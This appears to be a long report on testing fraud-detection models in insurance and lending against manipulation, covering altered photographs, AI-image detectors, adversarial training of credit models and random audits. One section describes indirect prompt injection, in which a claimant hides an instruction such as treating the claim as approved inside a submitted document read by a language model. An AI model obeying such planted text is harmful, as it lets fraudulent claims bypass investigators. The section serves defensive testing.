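The network does worse than a coin toss once the budget reaches four brightness steps, a change few people would notice. But a claimant may not be able to use the smallest budgets, because a change of 0.3 steps disappears when software rounds the picture to whole steps and saves it. Someone would have to feed unrounded numbers straight into the model to cause the fall to 92.7%.

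The test set of 123 pictures must contain rotated copies, since there were only 116 originals. If the training data also contained copies of the same mammograms, the test would have been unusually easy, and 95.9% would overstate the network's accuracy on new patients. The paper's text instead gives a starting accuracy of 97%, with detection rates of 97.7% for malignant tumours and 99.76% for benign ones. Those three figures cannot all be right, because overall accuracy must lie between the rates for the two classes.

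For an insurer, the more important gap is that accuracy counts mistakes in both directions, as the flip counts in *FraudBench* do. The network made 60 mistakes at a budget of 0.010, but the paper does not report how many were benign tumours called malignant, which would bring the patient money, and how many were malignant tumours called benign. A test for claims fraud should attack only the pictures of benign tumours.

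Amerirad and colleagues also tried a universal attack, which looks for a single pattern that works on many pictures. They show examples of it succeeding but give no success rate. Such a pattern would suit a fraud ring, because one member could compute it and others could reuse it. A lone patient is a less likely attacker, because she would need the scan file before the insurer received it, and either knowledge of the model or a good substitute for it. A clinic that submits hundreds of scans a year is better placed, and Amerirad and colleagues note that healthcare professionals sometimes take part in fraud. Even then, the altered scan would contradict other records that normally come with a cancer claim, such as a biopsy report.

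### Photographs of damaged cars

Luciano and colleagues argue that a slightly altered photograph could likewise make a motor insurer pay for much more damage than the car has, but they do not test this. The mammogram results may be a poor guide to car photographs, because research on cancer imaging cited by Amerirad and colleagues found that models for medical images were easier to fool than models for ordinary photographs.

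The nearest test on vehicle damage, in *CarDD* (2022), covers a simpler fraud in which a scammer submits a picture of an undamaged car. The paper introduced a public set of car damage photographs, and the researchers added 500 undamaged cars to their 374 test pictures of damaged ones. One model screened out undamaged cars, and a second located the damage in the rest. The second model's average precision, a measure similar to PR-AUC, fell by only 1.2%, although it fell sharply for small areas of damage. The result is reassuring for unaltered pictures of undamaged cars, but nobody altered a picture to deceive either model. The weakness on small areas also matters, because a claimant who exaggerates often starts with a small scratch.

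An insurer can run the missing test itself. It would take old claim photographs for which it knows the true repair bill and search for pixel changes that raise the model's estimate. The alteration has to survive the journey to the model, since phones compress pictures and the insurer's system may resize them. Amerirad and colleagues call an attack unstable if its effect vanishes after the picture is rotated, shifted or lit differently. A serious attacker would allow for this, so the test should search for a change that works on average over many versions of the file:

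$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\,c(t(x + \delta))\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $\delta$ the pixel change, $t$ a randomly chosen combination of compression and resizing, and $c$ the repair cost that the model estimates. Compression rounds values, which blocks the gradient much as the splits in a decision tree do. The tester can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation during the search, or use Square Attack, which needs no gradients. An insurer should run this version of the test before relying on compression as a defence, because small crops and flips rarely undid ordinary attacks in the experiments by Crawford and colleagues.

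### Detectors of AI-generated images

Insurers try to catch visible edits and generated scenes with software that detects AI-made images. In Verisk's survey of 300 American claims professionals, 65% said their firms used such tools from outside suppliers and 50% said their firms had built their own. A detector is a classifier, so a fraudster can look for a version of the picture that scores just below its threshold. Some detectors are open to anyone online, and he can check a picture against these as often as he likes before filing a claim, without the risk a card thief takes with each payment.

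Detectors often rely on faint regularities that image generators leave in fine detail. Compression and resizing discard this detail, so a detector that does well on original files may do badly on the files an insurer receives. An insurer therefore needs error rates for each condition, such as compression or resizing, as the invented example below shows. In the example, an insurer receives 10,000 photographs, 200 of which are AI-made.

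| Condition | AI-made pictures caught | Genuine pictures flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original files | 180 (90%) | 196 (2%) | 48% |
| After compression and resizing | 120 (60%) | 392 (4%) | 23% |
| After a deliberate attack on the detector | 20 (10%) | 392 (4%) | 5% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise the first row. The threshold must stay the same for every condition, because resetting it each time would make the detector look better than it would be in use. The last row needs an attack aimed at the detector, because ordinary compression does not represent a person trying to get past it.

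Published evidence on detectors in motor claims is thin. *The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud*, by the actuarial firm Milliman, reports that off-the-shelf tools gave mixed results and that advanced forensic tools often struggled. It also reports that people, including experienced professionals, identified manipulated damage photographs with 50% accuracy, no better than chance. Milliman's summary gives no sample sizes and no error rates for the tools. The 50% accuracy could also mean that people missed nearly every fake or that they suspected nearly every real picture, and these mistakes cost an insurer very different amounts.

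Still, the result is somewhat at odds with Verisk's survey, in which 58% of professionals felt very confident that they could detect edits to real photographs or videos. Only 32% felt the same about deepfakes. Asked about the main difficulties, 38% said that detection tools missed too many frauds and 35% said that the tools raised too many false alarms. These are opinions, but they concern both errors that a test should measure.

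Even a perfect detector of AI editing would flag some honest claims and miss some fraudulent ones. In the same study, 52% of consumers thought it acceptable to adjust brightness or contrast so that damage is easier to see. If a claimant does this with an AI tool, the detector would flag the picture, but the damage is real and the insurer owes the money. The detector would also miss a fraudster who submits an unedited photograph of someone else's car. The test set therefore needs edited pictures from honest claims as well as unedited pictures from fraudulent ones, each labelled by whether it misrepresents the loss.

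### Instructions hidden in claim documents

Claims also come with invoices, medical reports and letters, and an insurer may use a language model to summarise them or to recommend a decision. The model receives the insurer's instructions and the submitted document as one stretch of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so a sentence in the document can act as an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A claimant might add an instruction to treat the claim as already approved, printed in a colour that a human reader would overlook.

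A perturbation budget is of little use here. One sentence added to a 20-page report could change the decision, while a careless typist might change more characters without affecting it. It makes more sense to limit the test by what the claimant can submit and how many attempts he gets. He may also be able to practise at home, because several insurers could build their systems on the same commercial model he uses. He would not know the insurer's instructions to the model, so some of the text that works at home would fail on the real system.

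The tester needs to separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of changing the claim at all. Suppose an insurer takes 400 false claims that its system correctly sends to an investigator. The insurer reruns them unchanged, then with a harmless added sentence, and then with an added instruction of similar length.

| Version of the document | Claims no longer sent to an investigator |
|---|---|
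| Unchanged, second run | 8 (2%) |
| Harmless sentence added | 12 (3%) |
| Instruction added | 60 (15%) |

Language models can give different answers to the same text, which accounts for the 8. Of the 60 claims that escape with the instruction, about 48 do so because of its content. The insurer should repeat the test with many wordings and positions, and with the instruction inside a scanned page or photograph if the model reads those. The tester should also be able to revise the wording after each failure, since testing a single fixed sentence mostly shows whether the system resists that sentence.

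The harm an instruction can do depends on what the insurer lets the model decide. If the model can approve payments, one sentence may get the whole claim paid. If it only copies the invoice total into a field, and a fixed rule compares that total with the garage's own records, the instruction can at most change a number that the rule then checks. The tester should therefore record the resulting payment as well as the model's answer.

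Filters that look for instructions also raise false alarms. Genuine invoices often contain commands, such as "pay within 14 days" or "quote this reference", and a medical report may include an instruction to disregard an earlier version. The insurer can measure the false alarm rate by running the filter on a few thousand old documents from verified claims.

### How common are altered photographs and documents?

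Verisk reports that 36% of consumers would be at least somewhat likely to make a small edit that broke the insurer's rules, including 55% of Generation Z and 12% of baby boomers. These figures measure attitudes rather than actual edits. Fewer people approved of serious fraud, with 15% calling it acceptable to exaggerate damage in a photograph and 13% to create a picture of damage that never occurred.

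Verisk also found that 99% of the claims professionals had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents. This is compatible with a low rate of alteration. If one claim in 1,000 contained altered evidence and each professional's team had handled 5,000 claims, about 99% of the professionals would have encountered at least one. Verisk sells anti-fraud software and so has an interest in the result, although its study does give the sample sizes and dates. The publicity contains small errors. For example, the study gives the share of consumers who accept cropping out the background as 39%, while Verisk's press release (2026) gives it as 49%.

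A British analysis by the insurer Zurich and Quantexa, a data analytics company, found that criminals had used generative AI to fabricate supporting evidence in one in five fake claims, according to TechRadar's *'Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud'*. *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims* (Simms, 2026) reports that the insurer detected 4,359 fraudulent claims in the year to 30 September 2026. If the one-in-five figure applies to those claims, about 870 of them included AI-made evidence. More than half of the 4,359 were casualty claims, which typically concern injury or liability, so much of the evidence may have been documents rather than pictures of damage.

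TechRadar does not report how the two companies decided that AI had made a piece of evidence. If they used a detector, its errors would affect the figure. A detector that catches 70% of AI-made evidence and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag 20% of all evidence when the true share was about 17%. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the rest, it would flag 20% even if no evidence was AI-made. Quantexa also supplies the platform that Zurich uses to detect fraud, so both companies have an interest in the figure. An earlier article in The Independent reported only that Zurich had seen "several claims" with manipulated evidence. The problem may have grown since then, or Zurich may have started counting it differently.

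Readers could easily confuse this figure with two similar ones. *How Zurich is detecting 20% more claims fraud* (Hughes, 2026) describes an increase in the motor and casualty fraud that Zurich detects with Quantexa's platform. *AI Helping Rise In UK Insurance Fraud, Report Shows* (Poultney, 2024) reports that nearly one in five claim handlers believed many fraudulent claims now involved documents made or altered with AI. An insurer would be unwise to use 20% in a loss estimate until Zurich publishes a definition and a method.

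Other sources do not settle the matter. *Europe records the world's highest deepfake fraud rate* (2026), by the identity-checking company Sumsub, reports that AI-generated documents account for 5% of confirmed fraud, but Sumsub is also a vendor and its figure does not concern insurance claims. Aviva reports more AI-generated images without giving a share. The Association of British Insurers counted 93,900 detected frauds in 2025, according to LBC's *Insurance fraudsters ‘eyeing bigger payouts with average bogus claim at £14,300’*. Exaggerated losses were the most common type, with 26,900 cases, and a visible edit is an obvious way to support one. An insurer can get a better figure by having investigators check the evidence in a random sample of its own paid claims against the repaired cars and the original documents.

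### Building the test around the whole claim

A useful test starts with claims for which the insurer knows the true loss. The tester prepares several versions of each claim, including the unaltered file, all three manipulations, and the harmless edits that honest customers make. The pictures are then divided into one set for choosing thresholds and another for measuring results, and all versions of one car must stay in the same set. Otherwise the detector may just recognise the car, which was also the risk with the rotated mammograms.

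Each version should then go through the same channels as a real claim. The tester should keep and score both the original file and the file that reaches the model. If the detector works only on originals, the insurer can ask customers for them. Debevoise suggests requesting original files, along with other checks such as photographs from several angles, a reference object for scale, live video directed by staff, and site visits.

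Metadata, the information stored with a picture about when, where and with what camera someone took it, is worth testing separately. Milliman warns that fraudsters can easily get round metadata checks. Honest files may also lack metadata, because some messaging apps remove it. A tester can blank or alter the metadata in both genuine and false pictures and measure how much each error rate changes. If the detector loses most of its ability to tell them apart, it was relying mostly on the metadata rather than the image.

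When claimants take photographs in the insurer's own app, it is harder for them to submit a file edited beforehand. The app can also attach a cryptographic signature, which shows that nobody has changed the file since the app saved it. A signed file can still be a photograph of a screen or a print rather than of a car, so the test should include such photographs.

Other evidence is harder to fake consistently. *An Anti-fraud System for Car Insurance Claim Based on Visual Evidence* (Li, Shen and Dong, 2018) compares damage across claim photographs to catch people claiming twice for the same dent. An insurer can also compare the picture with the garage's parts list, the other driver's photographs, or pictures from when the policy began. Zurich's platform links a claim to others that share a person, an address or a solicitor. A tester who leaves these checks out will overestimate the losses,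 but a test that includes them must also let the attacker forge a matching invoice and count the cost of doing so.

The final result should be in money. The amounts below are invented, and "overpaid" means the payment above what the insurer owed.

| Manipulation | Share of attempts paid | Overpaid when the attempt succeeds | Average overpaid per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel change too small to see | 90% | £150 | £135 |
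| Visible edit | 40% | £1,800 | £720 |
| Generated scene | 10% | £6,000 | £600 |

The pixel attack has by far the highest success rate but costs the insurer the least. In this example, an insurer would save more by requiring a second photograph or a live video than by making the damage model robust to small pixel changes. The insurer should weigh that saving against the delay to honest customers. If 10,000 people a year each spent ten minutes on a video call, the check would take about 1,700 hours of their time and at least as much staff time.

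## Testing whether a defence holds

An insurer that finds its model easy to manipulate can retrain the model or change the checks around it. It then has to repeat the attack. An attack built for the old model may fail against the new one only because nobody has adapted it, so the insurer could mistake a weak defence for a strong one. Research offers little guidance for financial models. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 19 included an attack on a defended model, and 15 of those covered only one defence.

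### Training on attacked records

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked records that keep their correct labels. In the notation used for PGD, it looks for

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part finds the change $\delta$, within the allowed set $\Delta$, that raises the model's error most on record $x$. The outer part chooses the parameters $\theta$ that make this worst-case error as small as possible on average. In practice, training alternates between the two:

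1. Take a batch of training records.
2. Attack each record, using the model as it stands and changing only what the threat model allows.
3. Keep the original label, so that a disguised false claim still counts as false.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce the error on the altered records, usually along with some unaltered ones.
5. Attack the next batch afresh, because alterations that fooled the model a moment ago may no longer do so.

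Suppose false claims score 0.05 standard deviations higher than honest ones on some field, and claimants can shift that field by 0.1. After the shift, false claims score 0.05 lower than honest ones, so the model learns to give the field little weight. If the original gap were 0.8, a gap of 0.7 would remain and the field would keep most of its influence. The defence therefore depends on the allowed set $\Delta$. If the tester mistakenly leaves out a field that claimants can change, training may shift weight onto that field.

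### The Twente credit-scoring experiment

Niewzwaag and colleagues at the University of Twente tested whether training against one attack protects a credit model from others. They used about 396,000 Lending Club loans and let the attacks change six fields: income, debt-to-income ratio, credit card balance, share of the card limit in use, loan purpose and zip code.

FGSM, PGD and DeepFool altered only the four number fields. FGSM and PGD could move each field by up to a tenth of its range, and PGD took 40 steps. The fourth attack, salt-and-pepper noise, set some numbers to their lowest or highest value and swapped some categories to represent crude manipulation or bad data.

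The researchers trained six versions of each model: one on ordinary data, one for each of the four attacks, and one on a mixture of attacks. Altered records made up 20% of the training data for the five versions trained on attacks. The table shows the transformer's ROC AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan as safer than a randomly chosen default. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

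| Trained on | Unaltered loans | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Noise | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Mixture | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

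Training the transformer on either gradient attack, FGSM or PGD, protected it against both but not against noise. Training on noise did not help against the gradient attacks. Training on the mixture gave the best or close to the best score in every column. Logistic regression and the neural network behaved similarly. FGSM training raised the score under FGSM from 0.862 to 0.947 for logistic regression and from 0.873 to 0.952 for the neural network, but slightly lowered both models' scores under noise.

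Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller set of loans from Prosper, another online lending platform. All three models scored much lower there, at about 0.70 on unaltered loans. FGSM reduced the ordinary neural network's score from 0.698 to 0.588, and training on FGSM raised it to 0.811. Under noise, the same training raised the score only from 0.690 to 0.697. The transformer's score under FGSM rose from 0.643 to 0.712, a much smaller gain than on Lending Club data.

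### Better under attack than without one

The FGSM-trained transformer caught 68.4% of defaults on unaltered Lending Club loans and 94.4% after the FGSM attack. The attack would therefore have reduced a defaulting borrower's chance of approval from 32% to 6%, so an applicant would have had no reason to use it.

Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM and PGD shift the fields by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. The attacks apparently altered only the defaults, since the ordinary transformer classified 84.0% of repaid loans correctly both before and after each gradient attack. A model could then correctly label any altered loan a default, which may explain why recognising the shift helps so much. Some real applicants who round up their income go on to repay, and a model trained this way might refuse them.

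The attack was also almost certainly aimed at the wrong model, probably the undefended one. For logistic regression, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the budget, so an attack on the defended model could only have lowered the share of defaults it caught. But that share rose from 71.0% to 86.8%. If the attack did target the undefended model, the experiment shows how the defended model performs against applicants who tailored their records to fool the undefended one. It gives much less evidence about applicants who adapt to the defended model.

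The weak transfer to noise may have arisen because the Twente models relied heavily on zip codes, which only the noise attack could change. That would be a simpler explanation than the difference between types of attack. Their ROC AUC of 0.905 is high for Lending Club loans, on which models in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* reached about 0.71. The explanation would also fit the Prosper results, where the models used the borrower's state instead, scored about 0.70, and lost almost nothing under noise. Retraining without the zip code would show whether it is correct.

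Niewzwaag and colleagues call their attacks "stylised approximations of manipulation" and acknowledge that these leave out feasibility, incentives and the lender's own checks. For example, the attacks can raise an applicant's income without lowering his debt-to-income ratio. They also treat card balances as self-reported, although lenders often get them from a credit bureau.

Adversarial training had little effect on accuracy for unaltered loans, but the FGSM-trained transformer caught 68.4% of unaltered defaults, compared with 75.9% for the ordinary one. It also refused fewer people who would have repaid. Its ROC AUC hardly changed, so it had mostly become more lenient, and the lender could reverse this by moving the threshold. A fair comparison would set both models' thresholds to refuse the same share of good borrowers before attacking them.

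### The same defence on other models

Earlier results were less consistent. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues used *TabularBench* to compare ordinary and adversarial training on five types of neural network, which they attacked with CAA. The table shows the share of Lending Club defaults that each network caught.

| Network | Unaltered, ordinary training | Unaltered, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training |
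|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 73.9% | 7.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 69.5% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 65.5% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 15.6% | 53.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Adversarial training worked well for the first two networks, barely helped VIME, and ruined TabNet and STG. TabNet stopped flagging any defaults, and STG had been the most robust of the five before the training.

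A network can also refuse too many good borrowers, and this would not be visible in the robustness score. These percentages cover only defaults, so a model that refused every applicant would score 100%. A lender should always report the share of good borrowers refused alongside the robustness score.

Simonetto and colleagues also added synthetic records to the training data. One of the simplest methods, Cutmix, makes a new record by combining half the fields of one record with half the fields of another from the same class. It was the best method in 7 of the 20 combinations of network and dataset, and no method was consistently best. Accuracy on unaltered loans was a poor guide to robustness after ordinary training (correlation 0.15) but a much better one after adversarial training (0.76).

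Tabular foundation models are large networks trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. A lender gives such a model a new application along with a few thousand past loans and their outcomes, known as the context, and the model predicts the new loan's outcome without further training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tested two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. Both caught about 60% of unaltered Lending Club defaults, but only 9% and 10% after a CAA attack. The detection rate fell from 68% to 10% for an undefended XGBoost model and from 65% to 28% for a random forest.

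Standard adversarial training, which adjusts the model's parameters, raised the share of attacked defaults that TabPFNv2 caught to only 12%. The researchers then tried changing the context. They split the past loans into five groups, attacked one group while the model used the other four as its context, and put the altered loans back with their correct outcomes. After up to 20 rounds of this, TabPFNv2 caught 41% of attacked defaults. The defence did little harm to honest borrowers. Without an attack, the share of flagged loans that really defaulted fell from 33.9% to 33.4%. But the best adversarially trained network caught 70% of defaults under the same attack.

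Foundation models may also help attackers. A fraudster with some past records can use one as a substitute for the target classifier without training anything. Attacks built on TabPFNv2 cut XGBoost's detection of defaults from 68% to 33%. Attacks built on one of the older networks cut it to 10%, so foundation models make such attacks easier to prepare but not stronger.

### Attacks designed for the defence

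On a dataset of phishing addresses, TabPFNv2 with a context prepared using CAPGD, the gradient half of CAA, caught 94.7% of cases attacked with CAPGD. Under the full CAA, it caught 25.9%, compared with 25.2% for the undefended model. A firm that tested the defence only with CAPGD would have missed how little it helped against the full attack.

Defences often look strong because they block the attack used to test them, even though the weakness remains. Suppose a lender rounds declared income to the nearest €5,000 before scoring it. The gradient is then zero, as it is between the splits of a decision tree, so PGD fails. Yet an applicant who earns €42,400 can declare €42,600 and be scored on €45,000 instead of €40,000. Without rounding, the same lie would add only €200 to the income the model scores.

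Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences for image models from a single conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. They broke six completely and the seventh partly. One of their techniques is the same smooth approximation that gets round the compression of claim photographs. In the lender's case, this means treating rounded income as if it were unrounded when choosing which way to change the inputs.

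An adaptive attack is tailored to the defence it targets. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences, even though the inventors had generally tried to test them with adaptive attacks. In 2023, Carlini broke another defence, AI-Guardian, using attack code written by a language model, and found it no more robust than an undefended network. Simonetto and colleagues cite both papers for the view that only adversarial training is reliable. That view is slightly overstated, because a certificate also guarantees robustness against any attack within its budget, and the evidence comes mainly from images.

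Only one defence in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues was designed specifically for tables. The defender computes extra yes-or-no fields from the existing ones, creating rules that genuine records always satisfy. An attacker who doesn't know the rules will probably break one. But an adaptive attacker who learns them can add them to his constraints, just as he already does with the instalment formula. The defence works only while the rules stay secret, so the insurer needs to test it both against an attacker who knows them and against one who doesn't.

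### Signs of a weak test

Some results should make a tester suspect the attack before trusting the defence.

| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The model does better under attack than without one | The attack targets another model or leaves a telltale mark | Attack the defended model, and let the attack leave records unchanged |
| A larger budget does not lower the score | The search is stuck | More steps, more starting points, a search without gradients |
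| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | Hidden gradients | A smooth approximation of the step that blocks them |
| Random changes flip records that the attack missed | The attack is badly tuned or faulty | The same attack on an undefended model, where it should succeed |

The second sign, a score that stops falling as the attacker's budget grows, is harder to interpret with tabular data. An attacker who controls only three fields may run out of useful changes whatever the budget, so the score can level off even when the test is sound. In the tests of undefended foundation models, doubling the budget from 0.5 to 1.0 made almost no difference on the phishing data. But increasing the search from 50 to 200 rounds more than halved the share of cases the models caught, so the score had levelled off because the search stopped too soon.

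A simple check can distinguish between the two explanations. The tester takes each false claim that the classifier still caught after the attack and replaces its mutable fields with those of an honest claim that passed, then recalculates any dependent fields. If some of these copies pass while staying within the rules and the budget, the attack missed alterations it should have found. The test needs no gradients and takes minutes.

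The adversarial training results in *FraudBench* deserve similar caution, since they come from a single gradient attack.

### Training trees to expect manipulation

The usual form of adversarial training needs gradients, which tree models do not provide. Chen, Zhang and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019). Ordinary tree training selects the split that best separates the classes. Their method selects the split that performs best if records close to the cut-off cross it in the most damaging way.

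For example, an insurer that wants to identify 100 high-risk drivers can split on declared mileage or on the car's age, which it checks against the registration. Both splits wrongly flag the same number of safe drivers.

| Split | High-risk drivers caught | Of these, close enough to cross | Caught in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mileage above 10,000 | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| Car older than five years | 70 | 0 | 70 |

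With ordinary training, the classifier uses mileage, and with robust training it uses the age of the car. Robust training protects the insurer against drivers who lie, but if everyone tells the truth, the insurer catches 70 high-risk drivers instead of the 90 it would catch with ordinary training.

The original method allows the same maximum change in every field, so the car's age could change as much as the mileage. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2021) instead sets separate limits on increases and decreases in each field. That suits insurance better, since applicants gain from understating their mileage and almost never from overstating it.

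A firm can also keep its existing training software. It attacks the current model with a search such as MOEVA, adds the altered records to the training data with their correct labels, retrains, and attacks again. One round is seldom enough, because the new trees have new splits. The Twente experiment, *TabularBench* and the study of foundation models all left out defended tree models, so a lender would have to test how well either method works on loans.

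### Measures outside the model

Changing what people can submit, or how much they learn from the model's answer, may protect a model better than retraining it. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend plausibility checks and verification against outside sources, but did not measure the effect of either. The defences in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues all work on the model or its inputs. A firm therefore has to test these restrictions and checks itself, including the burden they place on honest customers.

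**Verifying declared fields.** If a lender asks for payslips, applicants can overstate their income only by forging a document. Asking everyone is wasteful, so the lender can rescore every application with income 30% below the declared figure and ask for payslips only where the decision changes. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 500 of them overstate their income, and 300 of those get a loan because of it. If the decision changes for those 300 and for 1,200 honest applicants, then 1,200 honest people have to send documents instead of 9,500. The burden falls hardest on people with irregular earnings, such as the self-employed. Applicants who overstate their income by more than the lender allowed for may still get a loan without being asked for payslips.

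Dropping declared income makes a model rely less on mutable features. It requires no extra effort from applicants and leaves them no income figure to falsify. But the model gets worse at telling good borrowers from bad. The home-loan models of Kireev and colleagues did too when their changeable fields were removed. The applicants most likely to suffer are those whose best evidence is what they declare on the form, such as a recent immigrant with a good salary and no credit record.

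**Limiting repeated quotes.** If the insurer allows each person five quotes, the driver who needed 40 to try every combination of answers can try only an eighth of them. Honest customers also ask for many quotes, mostly to compare levels of cover or see the price of adding a driver. The insurer can leave those choices unlimited and restrict only changes to facts such as mileage, so that the honest customers affected are mainly those correcting a mistake. A ghost broker can get round the limit by using many names. If the insurer also blocked suspicious patterns of requests across names, it would catch some brokers but also block families who share an address and a computer.

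Delaying feedback limits how often a fraudster can test a classifier. Someone who waits for each result before trying again can make about 30 attempts a month if answers take a day, but only three if they take ten days. The delay slows a ring much less, because it can file ten claims at once. Every honest claimant also waits nine days longer, a total of 90,000 extra days across 10,000 claims. Delay is hardly possible for card payments, because the customer is standing at the till. Withholding the score and the reasons is less disruptive, but it leaves honest applicants unsure what to correct, and lenders in the United States must give the main reasons for a refusal.

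To compare these measures with retraining, the tester runs the same attack against each one, adjusting the threat model to match. Verification adds the cost of forging a document, a quote limit caps the number of tries, and a delay reduces how many results the attacker sees before the next attempt. The tester also runs honest applications through each version. For the lender with 10,000 applications, the invented results might be:

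| Measure | False applications approved | Honest applicants newly refused or lost | Honest applicants asked for documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 180 | 150 | 0 |
| Dropping declared income | 90 | 600 | 0 |
| Payslips where income decides | 40 | 30 | 1,200 |

Adversarial training causes 1.25 honest applicants to be rejected for each false approval it prevents, and dropping income as an input causes almost three to be rejected. Asking for payslips loses about one honest applicant for every nine false approvals prevented, though it inconveniences far more people. The 40 dishonest applicants who are still approved have forged their payslips, and retraining the model would not stop them if the income they claim is plausible.

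## Checking a test against real cases and reporting it to supervisors

To compare defences, a lender has to know which past applications were false, but its records show only the ones that somebody caught. An insurer has the same problem with claims. Both can reduce it by investigating a random sample of accepted cases.

### Undetected fraud in the records

Undetected frauds stay in the insurer's records as honest claims, so they are mislabeled in the data used to train and test the next model.

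In the earlier example of 100,000 claims, the model flags 700 of the 1,000 frauds and 990 honest claims. Suppose the insurer then tries a new model on the same claims. The new model flags 600 of the 700 known frauds, 250 of the 300 unknown ones and 990 honest claims.

| | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 700 | 850 |
| True recall | 70% | 85% |
| Recall calculated from the records | 100% | 86% |
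| True precision | 41% | 46% |
| Precision calculated from the records | 41% | 33% |

The new model catches 150 more frauds, but the 250 frauds that only it flags count as false alarms. It therefore looks worse on both measures, and an insurer that trusted its records would keep the weaker model.

Robustness tests usually start from frauds that the model caught, and these may be cruder than the frauds that got through. If some claimants have already found an alteration that gets past the model, the test data will contain no labelled example of it.

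The size of the problem depends on who notices the loss. A cardholder who sees a strange payment usually complains, so the bank corrects the label, though perhaps weeks later. Lunghi and colleagues list this delay, called verification latency, among the particular difficulties of fraud data. Nobody complains about an inflated claim that the insurer has paid. A lender learns which borrowers default, but a default does not show whether the borrower lied. A borrower who lied and then repaid looks like any other good customer.

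Luciano and colleagues suggest treating attacks as a class for which the model has no training examples, and giving the model a general description of that class instead. This could help it recognise an unfamiliar kind of fraud, but the insurer would still need some confirmed cases to check whether the description was right.

### Auditing accepted claims at random

An insurer can find frauds that its model and staff missed by investigating a random sample of accepted claims as thoroughly as it would suspicious ones. If the model or the staff chose the sample, they would probably overlook the same frauds again.

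Suppose investigators audit 1,000 accepted claims and find that 6 involved manipulation. The estimated rate is 0.6%. With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different, so the insurer should also calculate a 95% interval. A standard method finds the lower limit $p_L$ and the upper limit $p_U$ from

$$P(X \geq 6 \mid p_L) = 0.025 \quad \text{and} \quad P(X \leq 6 \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

where $X$ is the number of manipulated claims in a random sample of 1,000. At the lower limit, a sample would contain six or more only 2.5% of the time. At the upper limit, it would contain six or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.3%.

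If the insurer accepted 50,000 claims that year and caught another 400 manipulated ones, the audit gives the following picture.

| | Low end | Estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated share of accepted claims | 0.22% | 0.60% | 1.30% |
| Manipulated claims accepted | 110 | 300 | 650 |
| Share of all manipulated claims caught | 78% | 57% | 38% |

Without the audit, the insurer's records would have shown that it caught every manipulated claim. The range is wide, but even its low end is more realistic than a perfect detection rate.

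The insurer can also use the audited claims to recalculate recall and precision, giving each a weight of 50 because it represents 50 accepted claims. It can train the next model on some of the audited claims, with corrected labels, and keep the rest for testing.

If an audit of 1,000 accepted claims finds only six frauds, the insurer has few examples to learn from and may want to check more of the claims that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 accepted claims fall in that group. The insurer audits 500 of them and finds five frauds, then audits 500 of the other 45,000 and finds one. These rates, 1% and 0.2%, suggest 50 frauds near the threshold and 90 among the rest. The estimated total is 140 frauds, or 0.28% of accepted claims, even though the auditors again found six in 1,000. This estimate is uncertain because 90 of the 140 frauds are extrapolated from a single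 claim. Still, the insurer can't skip the low-scoring group, because a successful alteration may push a score far below the threshold.

For each fraud the audit finds, the tester should note which fields were false and by how much, then run the model again with the true values. If the model flags the true version, the false values changed the decision. If the true version also passes, the claimant may have gained money without needing to evade the model. This check does not work for a staged collision, which has no true version. The results may also expose mistakes in the robustness test. For example, if three of six claimants lied about a field that the tester had held fixed, the threat model is wrong.

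### What an audit can miss

Investigators' mistakes also affect the estimate. If they find six manipulated claims in a sample of 1,000 but recognise only 70% of such claims, the estimated rate rises from 0.6% to about 0.86%. They may also mistake honest claims for manipulated ones, and an error rate of just 0.2% would account for about two of the six. An insurer can estimate both error rates by having a second investigator review some of the files without knowing the first one's answer, and by including a few old cases for which it knows the truth.

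Random audits often miss fraud by a small group. If a ring files 20 of the 50,000 accepted claims, an audit of 1,000 has only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them. The insurer has a better chance of finding the ring if investigators also look for claims that share an address, a garage or a witness with an audited one. They should keep any frauds they find this way out of the 0.6% estimate, since they did not choose those claims at random.

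If an audit of 1,000 claims finds no fraud, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the fraud rate is still about 0.37%, so roughly 180 of the 50,000 claims could be fraudulent.

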